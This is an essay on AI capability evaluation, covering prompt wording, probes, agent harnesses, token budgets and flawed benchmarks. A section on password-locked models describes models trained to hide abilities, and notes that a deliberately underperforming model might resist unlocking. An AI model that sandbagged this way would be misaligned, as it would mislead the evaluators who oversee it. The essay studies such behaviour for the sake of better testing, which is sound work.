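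Higher scores on these tasks did not always mean better reasoning. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a harder replacement, points out that in one task about geometric shapes, the answer was "triangle" whenever the description contained three line commands.

In 2023, the linguist Roni Katzir argued that a language model's performance cannot fall short of its competence. People can recover from a grammatical slip when they have more time, he said, but more time and resources don't help a model, so its errors show a lack of competence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, replied that models do recover from errors when the prompt contains examples or leaves room for reasoning.

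Andrew Lampinen's 2023 work on nested grammar supports them, since a few worked examples were enough for the models to do as well as people who had practised. In 2022, Michael Hahn and colleagues had instead degraded a model's record of the words it had just read, and it then handled complicated nested sentences much as people do. Testers choose the prompt, and Lampinen's choice changed the result, although Katzir is right that a given prompt always yields the same probabilities.

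### Asking a model and measuring it

Hu and Levy's own experiments concerned a choice that testers of people rarely have. To find out whether a model has learned a rule of English grammar, a tester can ask it whether "Every child have studied" is a good sentence. The tester can also skip the question and look up how probable the model finds that sentence compared with "Every child has studied". The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from the tokens before it:

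$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

The two sentences differ by one word, so a model that has learned the rule should give the correct one a higher probability.

Asking a model for a judgement about language adds an auxiliary demand, because the model has to understand what the tester wants and report its judgement. A child can speak grammatically for years before she can say whether a sentence is grammatical, let alone why.

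Hu and Levy compared measuring a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions. They tested six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 family and three from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two endings (for example, "the archer released the arrow" or "the archer released the interview"), and judge grammar. Measuring probabilities gave the best results, with a few exceptions. The models' answers also agreed less with their probabilities as the questions became less like next-word prediction.

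Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer questions about sentences is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the grammar. Vittoria Dentella and colleagues had asked GPT-3 to judge sentences with uncommon constructions and reported "a critical lack of understanding". Hu and Levy's results weaken that inference considerably, but the pair tried only three styles of question and included no worked examples, which might have improved the answers.

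Testers cannot always use the better method, which is to look up a model's token probabilities, because with many commercial models they can only ask questions. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any token they chose in one of its models.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, examined whether these demands handicap weaker models most, as they seem to do with young children. They tested 13 openly available models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model a question with measuring its probabilities. For two kinds of reasoning problem, they compared having the model write an answer with checking which of several given answers it assigned the highest probability.

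They called the difference between the easier and harder methods the demand gap, and measured accuracy in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time when choosing and 50% when writing, for example, the gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} - \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} \approx 1.4$$

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for word prediction, grammar and analogies, but not for problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one family of models, Pythia, the gap changed little with size. Hu and Frank also tested a single model on analogies and word prediction at ten points during its training, and the easier methods revealed its abilities earlier.

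If this pattern holds generally, a demanding test exaggerates the difference between small and large models. It will also make an ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size, when smaller models may have had the ability but been unable to meet the test's demands.

An easier method can also give a model too much credit. One problem asks for the price of a coat when the coat and a chair come to $13 in total and the chair is $10 dearer. The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. On problems of this type, small models gave a slightly higher probability to the correct answer than to the tempting one, but a far higher probability to various odd answers. A test that compares only $1.50 with $3 would count such a model as correct, even though the model would almost never write $1.50.

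Choosing an answer is not always easier for a model than writing one. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues in which models did better when they wrote their own answers, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately made the wrong options hard to rule out.

### Knowledge that does not reach the answer

A model's output probabilities come at the end of a long computation. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked at earlier stages of that computation to find out whether models contain facts that they fail to express.

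They began by defining knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, the tester collects plausible answers and forms every possible pair of a correct answer *a* and an incorrect answer *b*. Some scoring method *S* then gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge, according to that method, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

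$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

A model has full knowledge of the answer when *K* is 1.

External scoring methods use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability that the model would write the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. An internal method can also use the numbers the model computes along the way. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether an answer was correct. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a significantly higher *K*, averaged over many questions, than every external method.

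One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The correct answer is Volvo Buses, which made the B58 as a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Google's Gemma 2 model gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. Each of the two correct answers was paired with each of the four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked three pairs correctly, or two after adjusting for length. Asking the model whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

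The full experiment used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Gekhman and colleagues asked them of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampled 1,000 answers to each question, and had another language model mark the answers. If the sample did not include the correct answer from their dataset, they added it.

For every model and every type of question, the probe found more knowledge than the best external method. The average relative gap was 40%, so an external score of 0.5 would correspond to an internal score of 0.7. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

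For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter definition that also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Finding these answers by drawing more samples would be slow, since 1,000 failures in a row put the success rate below about 0.3%.

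The probe is unlikely to have learned the facts itself, because Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the test out of its training, and a simple classifier cannot work out who released an album that was missing from its training data. They also trained it mainly on right and wrong answers that the model had written, so there is no obvious reason why it would favour the answers that the researchers added by hand.

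A more serious limitation is that the experiment used only one wording of each question, because it already took so much computing. "Never in 1,000 samples" therefore means only that the answer never appeared with that prompt. A question that mentioned buses might have produced "Volvo Buses" immediately.

It is debatable whether knowledge of this kind counts as an ability. Suppose a neuroscientist could tell from a rat's brain cells which card was correct, even though the rat kept jumping at random. This would settle an argument about the rat's eyesight, because it would show that its brain registers the difference between the cards, but it would not show that the rat could choose the right one.

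The probe's results are good evidence that a model can distinguish a correct answer from wrong ones when someone supplies the candidates and reads its internal state, but not evidence that it can answer the question. Similarly, a person with a name on the tip of their tongue would recognise it at once but cannot produce it.

Gekhman and colleagues had modest success in turning this knowledge into answers. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly on average when they took the most probable token at every step. Letting the probe pick from the 1,000 samples raised the average to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but ensuring that requires already knowing the answer. The improvement to 23.7% is an ability of the model and probe together, and the rest remains hidden knowledge until someone finds a way to get the model to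 state it.

### Transitive inference

If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol. Psychologists call this transitive inference and have studied it in species from rats to wasps. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, used it to show how research on animals could improve tests of language models. They recommend looking for other explanations when a subject succeeds, varying the materials, studying the kinds of errors the subject makes, keeping claims about behaviour separate from claims about what produces it, and adapting the test to the subject.

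A draft of *Position* applies this advice to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model made no mistakes on short problems of the usual kind. The next test gave it a chain of seven items and asked about pairs that the prompt had not compared directly. It scored 97% when the items were animals in order of size and 92% when they were random strings of characters. When the prompt listed the animals in the reverse of their true order, the score fell to 78%.

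In the last version, which came from animal research, nothing indicated that the items had an order. GPT-4o saw two unrelated words at a time, chose one, and was told whether it was right. The seven words had a fixed order, each pair consisted of neighbours in that order, and the earlier word was always correct. GPT-4o learned each of the six pairs within three to five trials. When it then had to choose between words that had not appeared together, such as the second and the sixth, it scored 40%, roughly what guessing would produce.

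Rane and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. Its success did depend heavily on how the problem was presented, but some of the failures have other explanations. When the animals' sizes were reversed, the model had to ignore what it had learned about the sizes of real ones. In the trials with feedback, it had to infer, without being told, that the six pairs it was taught separately formed a single ranking, even though it could get full marks in training by memorising them.

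The draft describes similar behaviour in pigeons that had to pick the picture matching a sample. They memorised the right choices with a set of 24 pictures, but switched to a general rule with larger sets of up to 768. GPT-4o had only seven words. Testing it with a longer chain, or telling it that the words had a fixed order, would help show whether it could not make the inference or just did not need to.

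On the written problems, the model was more accurate with items further apart in the chain, as people, pigeons and macaques are. This suggests it wasn't always guessing when the prompt did not contain the answer, since distance should not affect the accuracy of guesses.

### Wording and reasoning models in 2026

Since 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write out their working at length before they answer, even when the prompt doesn't ask them to. Some recent experiments suggest that this has made the tester's wording less important, as one might expect.

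Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the admission test for American law schools. Ku used one prompt that asked for the answer, another that assigned the model the role of expert instructor and a method to follow, and a third that allowed only a single letter in reply. On 1,037 questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and no model showed a significant overall difference between prompts.

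GPT-5 had almost no room to improve, so its steady scores prove little. The results from two small models are more informative. One scored 56.7%, 57.9% and 56.6%, and the other was just as steady at a little over 60%. The second model's scores had ranged from 53% to 70% across prompts on a shorter test of 77 questions, but the difference disappeared on the longer one. Small samples can make wording look more important than it is. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise reports only modest changes in a small model's mathematics scores across five paraphrased instructions.

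Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, reached a much more alarming conclusion. They kept the instructions the same and reworded the problems, for example by making them more polite, swapping names, or setting them in an artist's studio. They tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, at temperature zero, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings of each problem.

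On school mathematics, the model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the original problems. It solved every rewording of only 38.2% of them, but at least one version of 99.2%. The gap between these two measures averaged 74.7 percentage points across all the models and benchmarks.

Much of that gap comes from the number of attempts. Suppose a model solves 95% of problems in any wording and its errors fall at random. The chance that it solves all 21 versions of a problem is

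$$0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$$

A model that is right about 95% of the time, however the question is worded, could therefore have a worst case of 38%. The best case, by contrast, can overstate ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, someone who guessed independently on 21 versions of a question would be right at least once more than 99% of the time. Thakur and colleagues describe every change from wrong to right as a capability that the original wording hid, but on MMLU many of these changes could be luck.

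Some of the rewordings may also have changed the problem. In the opening example, about the total thickness of four books, Phi-4 failed a version that turned the statements into questions, responding that it did not have enough information. The shortened form printed in the paper contains a question about how thick the books are but no measurements, so that response may have been correct. A language model had checked that each rewording kept the same answer. Thakur and colleagues found that using different models to write, check and mark the problems reduced the average share of problems that a rewording broke from 46% to as little as 34%. They did not compare the checks with human judgement.

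Their experiment still shows that individual answers are less stable than total scores suggest. With the temperature at zero, the model doesn't sample randomly, so a change in the answer comes from the wording. Ku's totals could stay the same even if each prompt led to different mistakes, as long as the gains and losses cancelled out. A total is good enough for comparing models, but a user who asks a single question cares whether that particular answer is right.

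Wording can affect measures of what a model tends to do much more than measures of what it can do. *AfriSyCo* (2026) studied how readily models go along with an assertion in the prompt. In 48 cases written in Twi, a Ghanaian language, the model Qwen3-8B chose the answer that the prompt endorsed 70.8% of the time before a paraphrase and 4.2% of the time after it.

Repeating a question in the same words can give a consistent answer without revealing that a different wording would change it. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes models that were asked to pick the most important genes from the same experimental data under two similar instructions. The models could produce nearly the same list every time they were given the same instruction, but the lists from the two instructions did not match. The instructions differed slightly in emphasis, which may account for some of the disagreement.

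## AI agents given better tools, larger budgets or further training

When a language model answers one question at a time, the tester's main decision is how to word the prompt. Many tests now involve longer tasks, such as playing a game, breaking into a computer network or proving a theorem. For these, the tester must also decide which tools the model can use, what information it keeps between steps, and how long it can work. Any of these decisions can change the same model's score.

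A language model produces only text, so it needs other software to act. This software, the harness, sends the model a description of the task and the available actions. The model replies with text that names an action, and the harness carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit. Developers call a model that works this way an agent.

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents with small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, lets a model reply with either ordinary text containing an action's name or a structured message. One action also needs two whole numbers from 0 to 63 for a position on the screen. The format is a small auxiliary demand, because a model that understood the game but couldn't follow the format would do badly.

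The model keeps nothing from its last reply unless the harness sends that reply back to it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of a long game may not fit. The harness can delete the oldest messages or have the model write a summary to replace them, which developers call compaction. The harness must also either keep or discard the private reasoning the model wrote before each action.

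### What GPT-6 Astra could remember

In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 even though it could finish much longer video games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began deleting the oldest moves.

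OpenAI built a version of the harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction. With this version, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the number of actions people needed is divided by the number the model took, and the result is squared. A model that takes 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1% for that level, so forgetting what it has learned can greatly lower its score even if it eventually finishes.

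ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses in September. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it, which for Astra meant preserving its private reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

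| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

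The Provider Adapter runs were better and cheaper at every level. Their scores are so close that the differences may be due to chance, especially since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. At maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels.

In the bottom row of the table, where reasoning effort was set to "none", the Provider Adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though Astra should have had little or no private reasoning to preserve. Preserved reasoning therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, and a fuller record of the game may have mattered as much.

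### Whose ability the higher score measures

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure because every company's models get the same minimal interface. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Part of that gap came from the harness rather than the new model. OpenAI's July experiment had already shown that Sol does much better when it can remember more.

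TNW argues that the 99.9% result was achieved by an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. OpenAI disagrees. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available and runs them that way in its own products, so it regards a test that discards the reasoning as a poor guide to real use.

OpenAI has the better argument about ability, because the 62.7% also came from a model combined with a harness. Under the Standard harness, the model has to decide what to write down, and Astra coped partly by inventing a compact shorthand for the positions of objects and the moves it planned. The people who set the human baseline did not need to do this, because they could remember why they had made their last move. As TNW notes, any developer can use the features behind the higher score, so the conditions that produced it are easy to reproduce.

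ARC Prize is right that scores obtained with different companies' memory features aren't directly comparable. It also believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes. A test of that ability partly measures how well the AI takes notes. ARC Prize now reports both scores under separate labels.

Results obtained with a harness deserve more suspicion when its designers have built in advice about the task. In early trials, researchers designed harnesses around a few of the public ARC-AGI-3 games and then tried them on the rest. On one game, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another, it scored 0% either way. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and carry out a suitable strategy, but the researchers contributed to that strategy.

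ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for finding its way, combat and predicting where patrols would move, then checked its predictions against what happened. Because Astra wrote these programs itself, the result is good evidence of what it can do with a computer, but a poor basis for comparing it with the human testers, who had no computer to program.

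### Letting a model work for longer

Testers usually limit a run by time, money or tokens. ARC Prize has a stated limit of $10,000 a run, though all twelve Astra runs in the table cost more. If a model reaches its limit without an answer, the score doesn't show whether it was close to finishing.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran six models on five benchmarks with far higher token limits than usual. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 percentage points to scores on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. Raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge of many subjects.

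More tokens made little difference on the other three benchmarks. The gain was 1.3 points on TerminalBench and 0.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, two programming benchmarks on which published tests already allow millions of tokens. It was also 0.3 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with a usual limit of about 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath result is the least certain, because it comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of error of 11 points.

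AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports a larger gain on the two programming benchmarks, about 25%, because it starts from a smaller budget. It starts from 1 million tokens, whereas McFadyen and colleagues start from the highest limits that published tests commonly use, about 7 million for one benchmark and 16 million for the other. Anyone who quotes a gain from a larger budget therefore needs to give both budgets.

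McFadyen and colleagues also let a model submit up to 999 answers in each attempt, and counted the attempt as a success if any answer was right. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger token limit added 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The lower figure better indicates how a model would do on a question nobody has answered, because no one could tell it when to stop. Even that figure may be too high, because an attempt counted as a success even if the model later replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

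Larger budgets help more consistently with hacking tasks, where a model can usually see whether an attack has worked. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same amount to the success rate. If *T* is the number of tokens, the success rate is roughly

$$S(T) \approx a + b\log_2 T$$

where *b* is the gain from each doubling. Suppose *b* is 5 percentage points. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens is about 4.3 doublings, so it adds about 22 points. Adding another 22 would take a billion tokens. The pattern has to end somewhere, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

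AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes tests on two simulated networks, a company's and one that controls industrial machinery. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement. A tester who wants to know what a well-funded criminal could do with a model therefore has to spend as much as the criminal might.

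Fixed token budgets affect the longest tasks most. AISI estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions for a week's. One of its simulated attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Budgets can also change how fast AI seems to be improving. Researchers often describe a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model completes at a chosen success rate. On AISI's short hacking tasks, the best models' time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the upward trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

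AISI had already said that its limit of 2.5 million tokens understated what models could do. It kept the limit because without it the models succeeded so often that nobody could calculate a time horizon. Like ARC Prize's Standard harness, the limit makes models easier to compare but hides some of their ability.

A larger budget does not help a model that has made an early mistake and cannot detect it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares hacking tasks with a defensive benchmark in which models search security records. Success in hacking rose with the budget because models could explore further and recover from mistakes. In the defensive tasks, models often spent the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the important evidence, and the most expensive runs did not necessarily score best.

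### Unsolved problems at $300 each

A model's score on mathematical research problems can depend on its budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. A model had to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

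Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that each model got one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Every failed attempt ended because the budget ran out.

Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the agent's setup. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems. It solved the original two every time, one in six attempts and the other in four, so those successes were not luck. Every solution to the other three cost more than the original budget allowed, with prices from $363 to $1,384.

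Astra had more attempts as well as a larger budget when it went from two problems solved to five, so the budget does not fully explain the rise. It solved one of the three extra problems in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three. If those were its true success rates, Astra would have solved about 1.2 of the three on average with the larger budget and a single attempt at each. This is only a rough estimate, because the samples are tiny and the setup varied, but repeated attempts may have mattered about as much as the larger budget.

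Epoch AI stresses that five out of 68 isn't a benchmark score. All the attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test. Solving three more problems therefore cost around $200,000, even though the successful attempts themselves were much cheaper. Someone who wants a particular theorem proved might accept that price, but would not know beforehand which problems Astra could solve.

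Epoch AI also made 172 attempts on the remaining problems, usually two to five per problem, and solved none. These failures show that Astra could rarely solve problems of this kind under these conditions, but they are weak evidence about any single problem. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%, and five with a rate as high as 45%, by the earlier method for setting a limit after repeated failures.

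Requiring proofs in Lean adds a substantial demand beyond finding an argument. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematical writing. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a major result that the written proof could cite. Astra might therefore have found arguments for some of the 68 problems and run out of money while translating them into Lean. However, Lean also prevents persuasive but faulty proofs from counting as successes, and mathematicians would need a long time to check hundreds of ordinary proofs by hand.

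By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. This shows that at least a quarter of the problems could be solved, but not that Astra could have solved them with a larger budget.

### Models trained to hide an ability

A tester can also train a model to do the task before testing it. Adjusting a finished model with a relatively small number of examples is called fine-tuning. This can bring out an ability that no prompt has revealed, but if the model still fails, the tester can't tell whether it had the ability in the first place.

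Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, hid abilities in models on purpose to test whether further training could recover them. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model's poor answers when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers by training the models further without the password. The locked model served as a positive control, and its score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

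On programming and mathematics problems, a handful of good worked solutions recovered nearly all of the hidden performance. A single solution often recovered most of it, and on every task except multiple-choice questions, 512 examples were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of the right answer contains much less information than a full solution.

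Training worked less well with poor examples. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, the locked models outperformed it but usually remained well below the level they reached with the password. More examples did not close the gap. Even with good examples, a large gap remained in one task, explaining the mistake in a piece of code. Greenblatt and colleagues suspect the locked model could not imitate those explanations well.

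If nobody can supply good answers, a tester may still be able to recognise them. Greenblatt and colleagues had the models attempt problems, marked the attempts, and trained the models towards the successful ones, a form of reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming. It worked less well in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak model, because it produced too few correct solutions to reward.

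These results are encouraging, but a password is an unusually simple way to hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the models to do the tasks well, so the hidden ability may have been easier to bring out than one a model had never used. In a small experiment, models that had learned the password rule from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that learned it later. A model that deliberately underperformed might be even harder to unlock, since it could respond to much subtler features of its situation than a password.

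### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it perform well, as long as the prompt doesn't supply the ability itself. A reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French like a professional, but it couldn't include a French dictionary. Training can also supply the ability.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest judging whether training revealed or created an ability by what the model could produce beforehand. Training revealed the ability if it made rare good answers common, and created it if the model can now give answers that it could not have reached before with any practical number of attempts.

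They show how large an improvement can be without any new ability. In a common kind of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. If *p*₀(*y*) is the original probability of an answer *y*, *R*(*y*) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of training is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a model gives the right answer 1% of the time. It is then trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β set to 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which raises its probability to more than 99%. Anyone who compared only the scores before and after training would think the model had learned something new. But if the right answer had started with a probability of one in a billion, the same training would raise it only to about one in 45,000.

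Testers can apply this idea by sampling many answers before training, but the result depends on how many they sample and what prompt they use. In Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the locked model gave so few right answers without the password that reinforcement learning did poorly, yet training on a few worked solutions recovered nearly all of its hidden performance. A tester who did not know about the password could have sampled the model, found almost no right answers, and wrongly concluded that the worked solutions had taught it mathematics.

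The amount of training is another clue. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that two models can have identical scores before training even though only one has the ability. They measure how much information a model absorbs from the training examples. Each time the model meets an example, they record how surprising it finds the right answer. An answer to which it gave a probability of 50% counts as 1 bit, and one that it was certain of counts as 0. Their measure is

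$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

where *ℓᵢ* is the surprise at example *i* just before the model trains on it, and *L*_test is the average surprise at new examples after training has finished.

Suppose two models start by guessing at yes-or-no questions, so their uncertainty about each answer is 1 bit. The first becomes certain of every answer after ten examples, and the second only after 500. Both finish with perfect scores, but the first has absorbed 10 bits from training and the second 500, so the first probably had most of the ability before training. If the answers were random, neither model would improve on new questions, and both would absorb close to 0 bits however long they trained.

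Needing only a little training doesn't prove that a model already had an ability, because one example can sometimes teach a rule. A person who knows that a message uses one of 25 possible alphabet shifts can find the right shift from a single decoded word. Some of what a model learns may also be about the format of the answers, such as replying with a letter instead of a sentence. Donoway and colleagues discuss both complications with simple theoretical models, but the measure still needs testing on a wide range of real abilities.

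Stronger evidence comes from testing models on questions that the training did not cover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on examples from one group of subjects and found that their performance usually recovered in the other groups too, even when each group had its own password. Examples about one subject are unlikely to contain the facts needed for another, so the models must have known many of those facts already. A tester could check this by training a model known to lack the ability on the same examples. If that model improved just as much, the ability probably came from the examples.

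### What testers now do about elicitation

AISI now tests leading models with several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how their success changes with budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing old and new models over the same wide range of budgets and stating what tools, feedback and repeated attempts each model was allowed. ARC Prize leaves extra tools off by default and says it will declare any it turns on.

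Epoch AI tests models four times on each problem in its separate collection of unsolved problems, giving them a Python tool, a command line and web search. It also hopes to try techniques from recent AI discoveries in mathematics (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). This would help show whether models failed because the problems were too hard or because the original setup was too simple.

Developers also use training to look for dangerous abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all planned to fine-tune models in their safety tests. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for abilities related to weapons and hacking by training it on examples from an earlier version of Claude. The experiments with Llama's flawed examples weaken the conclusions of such a test, because a model trained on a weaker model's work may not show everything it can do.

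AISI is trying to find the smallest budget that gives a reliable answer by checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks as it gets more tokens. This would save a lot of money, but a score can also stop rising because the harness doesn't let the model use the extra tokens well. On HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues found almost no benefit from a larger token limit, but when they let the models revise their answers, the share of attempts that produced a better-than-typical answer rose by 14 percentage points.

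## Failures caused by the task, the scoring or the user

A larger budget or a better harness cannot raise a model's score if the test rejects its correct answers. In a table of results, a wrong answer looks the same as a correct answer marked wrong. To tell them apart, someone has to read the question, the answer and the marking program for individual failures.

### Programming tests that reject working code

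SWE-bench, a programming benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from real free-software projects. In each case, somebody reported a fault, and a programmer fixed it and added tests to check the fix. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. Its fix must pass all of them, including older ones that check that nothing else has broken.

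A programmer writes such tests to check her own fix, so they may depend on details that nobody else would guess. One problem asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of programs. Its tests require a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions. A model can write a fix that works and still fail because it gave the function another name.

OpenAI had already tried to remove problems like this. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, three to each problem, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Over six months in 2025 and 2026, the best score on this set rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress.

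OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required specific details of the code that the description left open. In 26, the tests checked for things the description did not require. The remaining 7 had other faults.

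The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. An impossible problem will be among them, so this sample contains more faulty tests than a random one would. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the whole set would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true share may be higher, because OpenAI did not audit those 362. Its method could not find tests that were too lenient, since o3 would have passed them every time whether or not its code worked.

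Even 16.4% is a lot for a test on which the best models score about 80%. If no model could pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model that scored 80.9% would have solved nearly 97% of the sound ones. That figure is too high, because models do pass some of the faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI found that the models it checked had seen at least some of the problems or solutions in training.

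In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher then made the final decision, which put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also judged each flagged task and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

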